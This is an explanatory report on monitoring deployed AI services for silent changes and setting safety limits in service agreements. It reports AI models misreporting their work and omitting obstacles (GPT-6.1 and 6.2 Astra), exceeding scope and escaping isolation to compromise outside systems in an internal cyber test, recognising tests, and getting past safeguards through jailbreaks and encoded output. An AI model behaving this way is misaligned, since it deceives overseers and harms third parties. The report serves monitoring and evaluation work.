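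The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, but each comparison requires a group of responses. On live services, the monitor compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, so a change could take most of a day to show up.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The detection threshold was very strict, at 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so the monitor probably missed smaller changes. The 37 changes are also unconfirmed. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

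The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

One request an hour is also too few to catch a fault that affects only some requests. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests, so an hourly monitor would have encountered it about once every five days. One odd response among 24 would barely change the daily average.

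### Prompts with two likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model then picks the most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. On a few prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

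The paper also proves mathematically that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt, while the signal on a tied prompt grows without limit.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most endpoints this took fewer than 1,500 requests. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and at every later check it collects three new answers to each. For each prompt, it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share of the answers. The test statistic is the average of this distance over the five prompts.

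For example, if the reference answers to a prompt were split evenly between "A" and "B" and all three new answers are "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time. It will do so on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

In tests on nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The best of the older methods that use only the answers cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

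Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice from Together AI, which hosts open-weight models and had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days, so an operator using the same rule would wait four days for an alarm. Most of the endpoints were cheap, and the results may not carry over to the most capable models. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%. The method fails when the provider hides the first token, as some do when they hide the model's reasoning.

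### Fingerprints of 800 answers

Leshin and colleagues' monitor, mentioned earlier for its combination of fixed prompts and e-values, is much more thorough. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, and the answers form a "fingerprint" of the endpoint. Software converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that the monitor can measure how far apart two answers are. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old and the new fingerprint:

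2 × average distance between old and new answers − average distance among old answers − average distance among new answers.

If nothing has changed, the old answers differ from the new ones as much as answers within each set differ from one another, and the result is close to zero. The monitor adds up the results for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It uses e-values to accumulate evidence over successive fingerprints, and after an alarm the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

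Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to a model they hosted. The monitor detected four of them at the next hourly fingerprint: a different model family, a new version, different serving software and lower-precision weights. It took 18 fingerprints to detect the fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were too few trials to calculate an accuracy figure comparable with the AUCs above.

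The prompts are the same for every endpoint, so the monitor can also compare companies that host the same model. In November 2025, it raised an alarm at nearly every fingerprint of one host of the open-weight model Kimi K2, but raised none for the developer's own endpoint. Border inputs are less suited to such comparisons because they are specific to one model, and the operator may have to find new ones after each change.

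### Alarms about harmless changes

These monitors detect harmless changes as readily as harmful ones. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues got an alarm for Parasail, another host, and the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking found affected only the text of the tokens, not their probabilities, and probably came from a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

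A change in settings can also cause a false alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies that resell access to models provide the model they advertise. Its prompts ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour, because models differ in which options they choose most often. The test compares how often each option is chosen with how often it is chosen at a trusted endpoint. One audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. Some models fail the audit after a minor change in settings, even though they are the models advertised.

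A sensible use for such an alarm is to trigger a proper safety test, much as Chauvin and colleagues propose. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the assistant's operator would have to run about one extra safety test a year, which it could easily do.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of this kind. It compares the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so any differences are between known releases and are not evidence of a silent change. One test used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers asked each question alone and again inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's rules.

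| Questions answered directly | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 clearly became more cautious. GPT-3.5's rise from two answers to eight could be due to chance, and the jailbreak worked on that model almost every time in both months.

Other results show that a change in formatting can look like a decline in quality. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. A customer whose software ran the code automatically would have had a serious problem, even though the code had improved.

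The study originally also reported a steep fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the June version looked far worse. The critics then tested 500 composite numbers without small factors and concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task. A later revision of the study added composites, including easy ones such as even numbers, and reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June. The size of the decline therefore depended heavily on which numbers were in the test.

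Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, a precaution that many later studies omit. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When they repeated the survey on the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

### A safety test with a stated resolution

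Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, bases a method on this precaution. A disposition is a stable tendency of a model, such as refusing dangerous requests. The test has three sets of questions. The first tests for self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. The second tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings. The third consists of 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classifies each answer as acceptable or not, and the result is the difference in the share of acceptable answers between the two models being compared.

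Each model answered every prompt twice. The two runs should differ only by chance, and the typical difference on self-interest was about 3 percentage points. Kaplan also reports the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

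This resolution is coarse for the assistant, which fulfilled 50 of 500 forbidden requests a day in the earlier example. If live requests behaved like the test questions, a rise of 11 points would mean 105 breaches a day and put the assistant over its limit, but the test would miss such a rise at least one time in five. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a change of five points would require about 170 to 740 harmful requests, which is still a small number for an automated test.

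Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so adding questions improves precision more than a better grader would. Kaplan argues that the grader's mistakes largely cancel out because the same grader scores the model before and after a change. The repeated runs support this only for an unchanged model. Fiedler's graders, described earlier, judged one model much less accurately than another, and mistakes of that kind do not cancel out.

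To check that the test could detect real drift, Kaplan trained copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
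|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Even training data that was three-quarters harmful made no detectable difference when the model reasoned before answering, but the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning switched off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. A monitor that tests only the default setting could therefore pass a model that behaves badly for customers who turn reasoning off to save money. The operator should test every setting its customers use.

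Averages can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall score barely changed even though acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan tested two small open-weight models with deliberately induced drift, but did not test closed models or provider updates. Results for the same model also varied by up to about three points between servers. An outside monitor can't choose which server answers, so its real resolution would be somewhat worse than stated.

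### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares how ChatGPT, under a single model name, responded in August and October 2025 to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded the answers for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. The August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. In October, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening prompts themselves through the API.

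In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put that ratio at about 2.6 to 1. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. But GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which suggests that the difference came from a change in ChatGPT-5 rather than in the testing procedure.

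The change was an improvement, and OpenAI had not promised stability. The model name ended in "latest" and, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was currently using. Such names are unsuitable for customers who need a fixed version. The result also means that a safety auditor's test from August could be badly out of date by October.

### Product layers that the test does not reach

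Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the same conversations in the ChatGPT app, copying every message by hand. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 7.4 in the app and 12.7 through the API, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app. An API audit would have made GPT-4o look considerably worse than it was for ordinary users. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

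An app may add its own system prompt, filters and rules for switching between models, and a change to any of these can make behaviour worse while the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor that sent test prompts to xAI's API would presumably have missed all three, just as one that tested Anthropic's API would have missed Claude Code's decline in 2026.

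The assistant's operator can avoid much of this problem by sending the test prompts through the finished product, as a user would. The test then covers the system prompt and the filters. It still misses faults that depend on a long conversation or a pause in it, unless it includes such cases.

### Rules for accepting an update

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies building on a model set rules in advance for what an update may change. The paper calls these rules "production contracts", although the provider doesn't sign them. For a programming assistant, the rules might require that over 95% of its database code passes the tests, that all structured output has the right format and that no code has a security flaw. The company sorts its test prompts by type of risk and applies each rule separately. If an update breaks any rule, a "compatibility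 gate" holds it back for review.

In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login functions remained stable across models, while structured output often broke. A single overall score would have obscured this difference. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next day. They suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but with so few runs the failure could easily have been random.

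Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Rules that allow no failures are also impossible to verify with so few prompts. Even if all 125 answers from five runs were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4%.

A test gate can hold back an update only if the company can keep using the old version. It can do so with a fixed snapshot for as long as the provider offers it. If the provider changes the model behind an existing endpoint, the new behaviour is already live when the test detects it, and the company can only adapt its prompts or switch to another model.

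### Models and providers that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the service treats test prompts like any other request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them which were which. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance, and within each closed-model family the newest model did best.

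This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. Kaplan cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changed when the models said they were being tested. Kaplan's own questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, but the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. That is reassuring about accidental drift, but it is little evidence about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

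The main danger for a monitor is that a new version may recognise more of the test prompts than the previous one did. If it also responds more carefully to the prompts it recognises, its test results will improve even if it treats real users no better.

A provider could also treat test traffic differently without involving the model, since an identical one-letter request every hour is easy to spot. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller could send suspected audit prompts to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues expect reputational risk to deter providers, which seems plausible for a large company but less so for an anonymous reseller.

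### Secret and rotating prompts

Keeping the prompts secret helps against both problems, but only for a while, because the provider receives each prompt the first time it is sent. An auditor who wants to stay unpredictable has to keep replacing prompts, which makes the results harder to compare.

Suppose the operator has 200 test prompts and the assistant always fails the same 40. Repeating the set gives a failure rate of exactly 20% each time, so even a small change in the model is easy to notice. If the operator instead draws 200 new prompts of the same general difficulty each time, the failure rate will typically range from about 14% to 26% even if the model has not changed. Kaplan replaced the self-interest questions after the preliminary run, and the measured effect of the harmful training fell from about 18 points to 12. The first estimate was imprecise enough that the drop could have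 been chance, but in routine monitoring it might have been mistaken for an improvement.

As a compromise, the operator can replace 50 of the 200 prompts each round and compare results only on the 150 that both rounds share. The new prompts join the comparison in the next round. The operator can also keep one old set permanently and compare its trend with results on fresh prompts. If results improve on the old set but not on fresh prompts, the model or the provider may have learned the old set, though with 200 fresh prompts a gap of five points could still be due to chance.

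Border inputs are harder for a provider to learn than the fixed prompts of Leshin and colleagues, because the monitor finds different ones for each model and can look for more at any time. The fixed prompts, however, allow comparisons between hosts and over long periods.

Kaplan suggests drawing safety prompts unpredictably from real use to make them harder to recognise. The assistant's operator could do this with users' permission. An outside auditor would have to rely on a public collection such as WildChat, which is a few years old and also available to the providers.

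## How much unsafe behaviour an agreement can tolerate

The assistant's 0.1% limit allows 100 policy breaches a day, or 36,500 a year. Better sampling and testing can show whether the service meets that limit, but somebody still has to decide whether 36,500 breaches is too many. Engineers settle this question for uptime with an error budget, which assumes that one failure is about as bad as another and that some number of failures is acceptable. Those assumptions work well for pages that fail to load but are much harder to defend when the failure is dangerous advice.

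### When one failure is worse than another

A failed request usually delays the user by a few seconds, and a second attempt often works. Even so, Google advises teams with little traffic to consider the impact of a single failure. If each request is valuable and nobody will retry it, a business may want to investigate every failure, and an alarm based on the error budget comes too late.

Policy breaches vary far more in severity than failed requests do. If a day's 100 breaches are all clumsy refusals or rude remarks, the operator has a quality problem it can fix over the next few weeks. If they all give wrong doses for children's medicine, the operator should take the assistant offline that day. The burn rate is 1 in both cases, which is too low to page an engineer.

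An error budget also lets the operator use up any failures that remain. If the assistant breaches policy only 60 times a day, it finishes the month with 1,200 breaches left in the budget, and by the usual logic the operator could rush out a release that it expects to cause 1,200 more. That may be defensible if the breaches are rude remarks, but if they are dangerous advice, it would mean accepting harm to more people because fewer than expected had been harmed so far.

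### Separate budgets and weighted scores

The simplest remedy is a separate budget for each level of severity. The assistant's might look like this:

| Level | Example | Limit | Allowed per day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A rude remark | 0.1% | 100 | Burn-rate alarms |
| Serious | A wrong dose of a common medicine | 0.001% | 1 | People read every flagged case |
| Critical | Working instructions for a weapon | No budget | None | One confirmed case starts an investigation |

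The stricter limits are harder to verify. To confirm the second limit, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random conversations without finding a serious breach, which would take more than three years. A narrow grader can help, because one with a specificity of 99.996% would wrongly flag only about four of the assistant's conversations a day. People can easily read that many, but they still wouldn't see the breaches the grader missed.

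The critical level has no budget because a limit of zero works badly as an objective. The first case breaches it, and later cases don't change the result. Every case is still useful as a trigger for an investigation. Hospitals similarly investigate each "never event", such as an operation on the wrong part of the body, however many other operations went well.

An operator that assigns the severity levels itself has a reason to assign low ones. A serious breach uses up a thirtieth of its monthly budget, but the same breach reclassified as minor uses up only a three-thousandth of the larger budget for minor breaches. Written examples for each level would make this reclassification harder. Existing company documents offer limited help with these examples, because the best-known thresholds are for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of systemic risk from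 Californian and EU law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises the definition as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, so advice that killed one user would fall far below the threshold.

Some operators may prefer a single score that gives serious breaches more weight. Suppose a rude remark counts as 1 point and a wrong dose as 50. The current version of the assistant produces 2,000 rude remarks and 10 wrong doses a month, and a new version produces 1,000 rude remarks and 25 wrong doses. The new version looks better, with 2,250 points against the current version's 2,500. If a wrong dose counts as 100 points instead, the new version looks worse, with 3,500 points against 3,000. A manager who sees only the final score would not know that the decision depended on the weight.

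The weights also imply trade-offs that few people would accept if someone stated them openly. If a set of weapon instructions counts as 1,000 points and a rude remark as one, an update that removes 1,500 rude remarks and adds one set of weapon instructions improves the score. A weighted score can help a team decide what to work on next, but it is a poor basis for a contractual limit.

### Safety performance indicators for self-driving cars

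UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, uses thresholds differently. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether a claim in that argument is still true.

A developer might assume that its cars will pass within a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 kilometres. If they do so five times in that distance, the assumption is probably false, even if no car has hit anybody. The developer then has to find out why, and correct the car or the argument. Close passes are much more common than collisions, so they can expose a problem before anybody is hurt. Waiting for deaths would take far too long, because American roads have only a little more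 than one death per 100 million miles driven.

The assistant's operator could do the same for weapon instructions. Suppose it argues that they will reach a user only once in 100 days, because 100 conversations a day ask for them, the model complies with 1% of these requests, and a filter stops 99% of the resulting answers. Multiplying these gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a day. Each assumption can have its own indicator:

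| Assumption | What the operator counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests a day | Requests on the subject | 150 in a day |
| The model complies with 1% | Answers stopped by the filter, normally about seven a week | 15 in a week |
| The filter stops 99% | Misses when testers give it 1,000 harmful answers, normally about ten | 20 misses |

If an update makes the model comply with 5% of the requests, the filter will stop about five answers a day, and the second indicator will cross its threshold in roughly three days. The chance that any instructions have reached a user by then is only about 14%. An operator that counted only the instructions that reached users would wait an average of 20 days for the first case.

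The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the filter works equally well on every harmful answer. Somebody might get the model to write its answer in a code that the filter can't read. If a tenth of the harmful answers took that form, instructions would reach users about once every ten days instead of once every 100, while all three indicators stayed normal. The operator would need another check for this, such as having people try to defeat the model and the filter together. UL 4600 leaves the choice of claims and thresholds largely to the developer, so the indicators can all look good because the argument omits something important.

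AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The assistant's operator would have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since every model update could invalidate part of its safety case.

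### Should the agreement name a number?

The main argument for an explicit tolerance is that every service already has an implicit one. Suppose a stricter filter would reduce dangerous medical answers from ten a month to two, but would also block another 6,000 harmless questions about health. Some of the people blocked might have learned that a symptom needed urgent attention. The operator chooses between these outcomes whenever it adjusts the filter. If it writes the limit down, customers and critics can at least dispute the choice. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 and later relaxed the restriction.

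An agreement that demanded zero breaches would hide the choice of how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate, but the parties would still face it. The provider could either refuse nearly everything or promise something it knew it could not deliver.

One argument against tolerating a set amount of unsafe behaviour is that the people who agree to it are often not the ones harmed. In an outage, the customer who signed the agreement loses business and gets the service credit, but when an assistant helps someone write threats to a former partner, the victim has signed nothing and may never have used the assistant. Even ordinary users rarely know what limit the operator has agreed to. A number in a contract can also make a breach seem authorised, because staff who see 80 breaches against an allowance of 100 have little reason to investigate any of them.

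An average can also hide a higher risk to some users. If 2% of the assistant's conversations are in Japanese and all 100 daily breaches occur in them, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but the rate for Japanese conversations is 5%.

Some other fields that impose risks on people who did not choose them state openly how much risk is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally tolerate, and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom the risk is imposed. Anyone who creates such a risk must also reduce it further wherever reasonably practicable, even if it is already below the limit. These limits answer the objection only in part, because a public body sets them and a private contract has no comparable standing. But they suggest a better form for the contract, in which the limit is a maximum rather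 than an allowance to use up, and is stricter for risks to people outside the agreement than for risks to those who signed it.

### Failures hidden by a good average

An average over the requests people happen to make doesn't show how the service holds up against an attacker looking for requests that fail. If a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts are 0.3% of one day's traffic, and a single harmful answer uses 1% of the day's budget. A low rate in live traffic may also mean only that nobody has found the right attack yet, and once somebody publishes it, thousands of people can use it within hours. OpenAI therefore tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks separately from its other safety tests, and distinguishes fixed attack prompts from attacks that develop over several turns.

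Long conversations are another weak spot. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Suppose 1% of the assistant's conversations are very long and 5% of those contain a breach, compared with 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.0995%,

which is just within the limit. About half of all the breaches then come from 1,000 conversations a day, and the people in them have a one in 20 chance of encountering a breach. Some of them may be the users who depend on the assistant most. The operator can find this by reporting the rate by length of conversation, but only if graders read long conversations to the end.

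Users can ignore a bad answer, but agents act through software tools and can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a database or breaking into a computer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. If agents take a million actions and 20 of them make up one break-in, 99.998% of the actions were acceptable, but that percentage doesn't reflect the harm to the company whose systems they entered.

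Some failures count as successes because no indicator covers them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on unintended communication between agents, a problem few people would have thought to list for a chatbot a few years ago. An operator can't set a meaningful budget for such cases in advance, but it can ask its reviewers to report anything that seems wrong, whether or not it breaks a rule, and investigate each new kind of case.

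### A budget that lasts 26 seconds

Very strict limits are also hard to enforce through monitoring. Google gives the example of a service that promises 99.999% availability, where a total outage uses up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds. Many monitoring systems do not collect measurements that often, and alerting an engineer takes more time. Google concludes that engineers cannot meet this target by responding to alarms, so they have to design the service to make a total outage extremely unlikely.

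The assistant's limit for serious breaches is equally strict and allows 30 a month. A model rarely goes wrong in every conversation, so the budget would normally last longer than 26 seconds. Suppose 50 requests a day would lead to a serious breach if the model fulfilled them, and it normally fulfils one of them. If a faulty update makes it fulfil all 50, the monthly budget runs out in about 14 hours. Reviewers who read 240 random conversations a day would have read about 144 by then, and there is only a 7% chance that they would have seen any serious breach.

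A narrow grader that checked all the traffic would do much better. It would flag about two conversations an hour instead of the usual five a day, and that increase should be clear within three hours. But by then about six people would have received seriously harmful advice.

For harms this severe, it is better to design the system so that one mistake cannot cause damage. The operator can put a filter behind the model and require an agent to get permission before it deletes files or sends money. The operator can then monitor whether these barriers still work.

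### Releasing to a few users first

Google also suggests limiting how many people a faulty release can reach. If engineers first give a change to 1% of users and it fails for all of them, the 26 seconds become 43 minutes.

The benefit is similar for an AI model. An operator that grades 1,000 conversations a day needs about 12 days to detect a doubling of the assistant's breach rate. If the new version handles only those 1,000 conversations, or 1% of the traffic, it causes about 12 extra breaches in that time instead of 1,200. The operator can also compare the two versions over the same days, so that a change in the news or the mix of cases affects both. The grader may still be more accurate with one version's style than with the other's.

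Small rollouts are much less useful for detecting rare harms. To detect a doubling of serious breaches from one to two in 100,000, the operator would need about 1.2 million graded conversations, which would take more than three years to collect from 1% of the traffic. The operator also has to measure the right thing, because users may like a model that behaves badly. When OpenAI first tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group, the users seemed to like it.

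OpenAI also limits who can use its most capable models first. It announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would initially get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to get it within days. Limiting early access reduces the risk of misuse while OpenAI watches for problems, but it is a weaker test of ordinary use, because the selected organisations probably ask different questions from the public and are unlikely to attack the model.

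### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before anyone outside the company can use it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended in 2023 that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The word "sufficiently" leaves them a lot of discretion. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

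The following month OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model behaved worse than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

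GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An indicator based on completed tasks would probably have risen, perhaps partly because of the same persistence that made the model unsafe. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests, before any customer could be harmed, which is a clear advantage over an alarm on live traffic.

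Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids some of the difficulties of an absolute limit. The company doesn't have to know how often either model will deceive people in live use, as long as it can tell from the same tests that the new one is worse. Those tests have to resemble real use, though, since Williams and colleagues found that scores on difficult cases were a poor guide to changes in live behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also simulated deployment using its staff's traffic on Codex, its coding agent.

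Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" does not tell customers where the bar is. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, suggests that the bar allows some regressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's summary of its safety tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1. Resistance to jailbreaks had also got worse, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses. Accepting some regressions may be reasonable when a model improves elsewhere, but it means weighing one harm against another, as people do with a weighted score.

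GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. The scores alone can't establish that, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from a model that couldn't recognise the tests.

A gate that compares each model only with the last one can also miss a gradual decline. If it allows a 10% increase in breaches per release, seven releases can nearly double the rate. The operator should also compare every new version with a fixed older one, such as the version in service when the customer signed the agreement.

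## Who measures, who pays, and what the law requires

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra itself and decided alone that the results were not good enough. A company that depends on somebody else's model may want a say in both the measurement and the response, and an SLA is one way to get it. Uptime is fairly easy to measure because the provider and the customer see the same error codes. Policy breaches are harder to measure because somebody has to judge the model's answers, and everyone in a position to do so has an interest in the result.

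### Provider, customer and auditor

Suppose the assistant's operator buys its model from a provider under a contract that limits policy breaches to 0.1% of conversations. The provider knows when it changed the model, the classifiers or the servers, and whether other customers have the same problem. It usually can't see what happened after an answer, such as whether a user took the wrong dose. The contract may also restrict what it can read. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, inputs and outputs are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may use them only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations. An agreement about breaches would have to make grading conversations one of those obligations. The provider also benefits if the measured breach rate is low, because it avoids paying credits.

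The operator has the conversations, the complaints and the order database, but it doesn't know what the provider has changed. A high breach rate earns it a credit from the provider, but it would prefer to report a low one to its own customers. A contract could use this conflict by requiring the operator to give both the same figure.

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring deployed AI, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints about "information asymmetry in monitoring". Companies often can't share activity logs because the logs contain personal data or because they have promised their business customers privacy. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.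 The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring.

How accurately an independent auditor reports can depend on who pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of a group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A chatbot's breaches are harder to measure than smoke, so an auditor of AI services who wanted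 to please a client could misreport them even more easily.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises similar concerns about AI audits. An auditor may have helped design the controls it checks, or may agree to leave the main risks out of its review. A customer could then mistake a narrow favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and stands to gain from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the concern is justified.

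Audits are also infrequent. A participant in the NIST workshops described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events", whereas the assistant's error budget covers 30 days. In practice, the provider or the operator should probably grade conversations every day, and an auditor should regrade a random sample of them, including some that the grader passed.

### Settling a disputed grade

AWS customers must claim uptime credits themselves. They have until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, and must list every five-minute interval in which a request failed. AWS pays if it confirms the claim. This works because AWS can compare the customer's logs with its own. If a claim concerned policy breaches, the same procedure would let the provider decide whether its own model's answers were acceptable.

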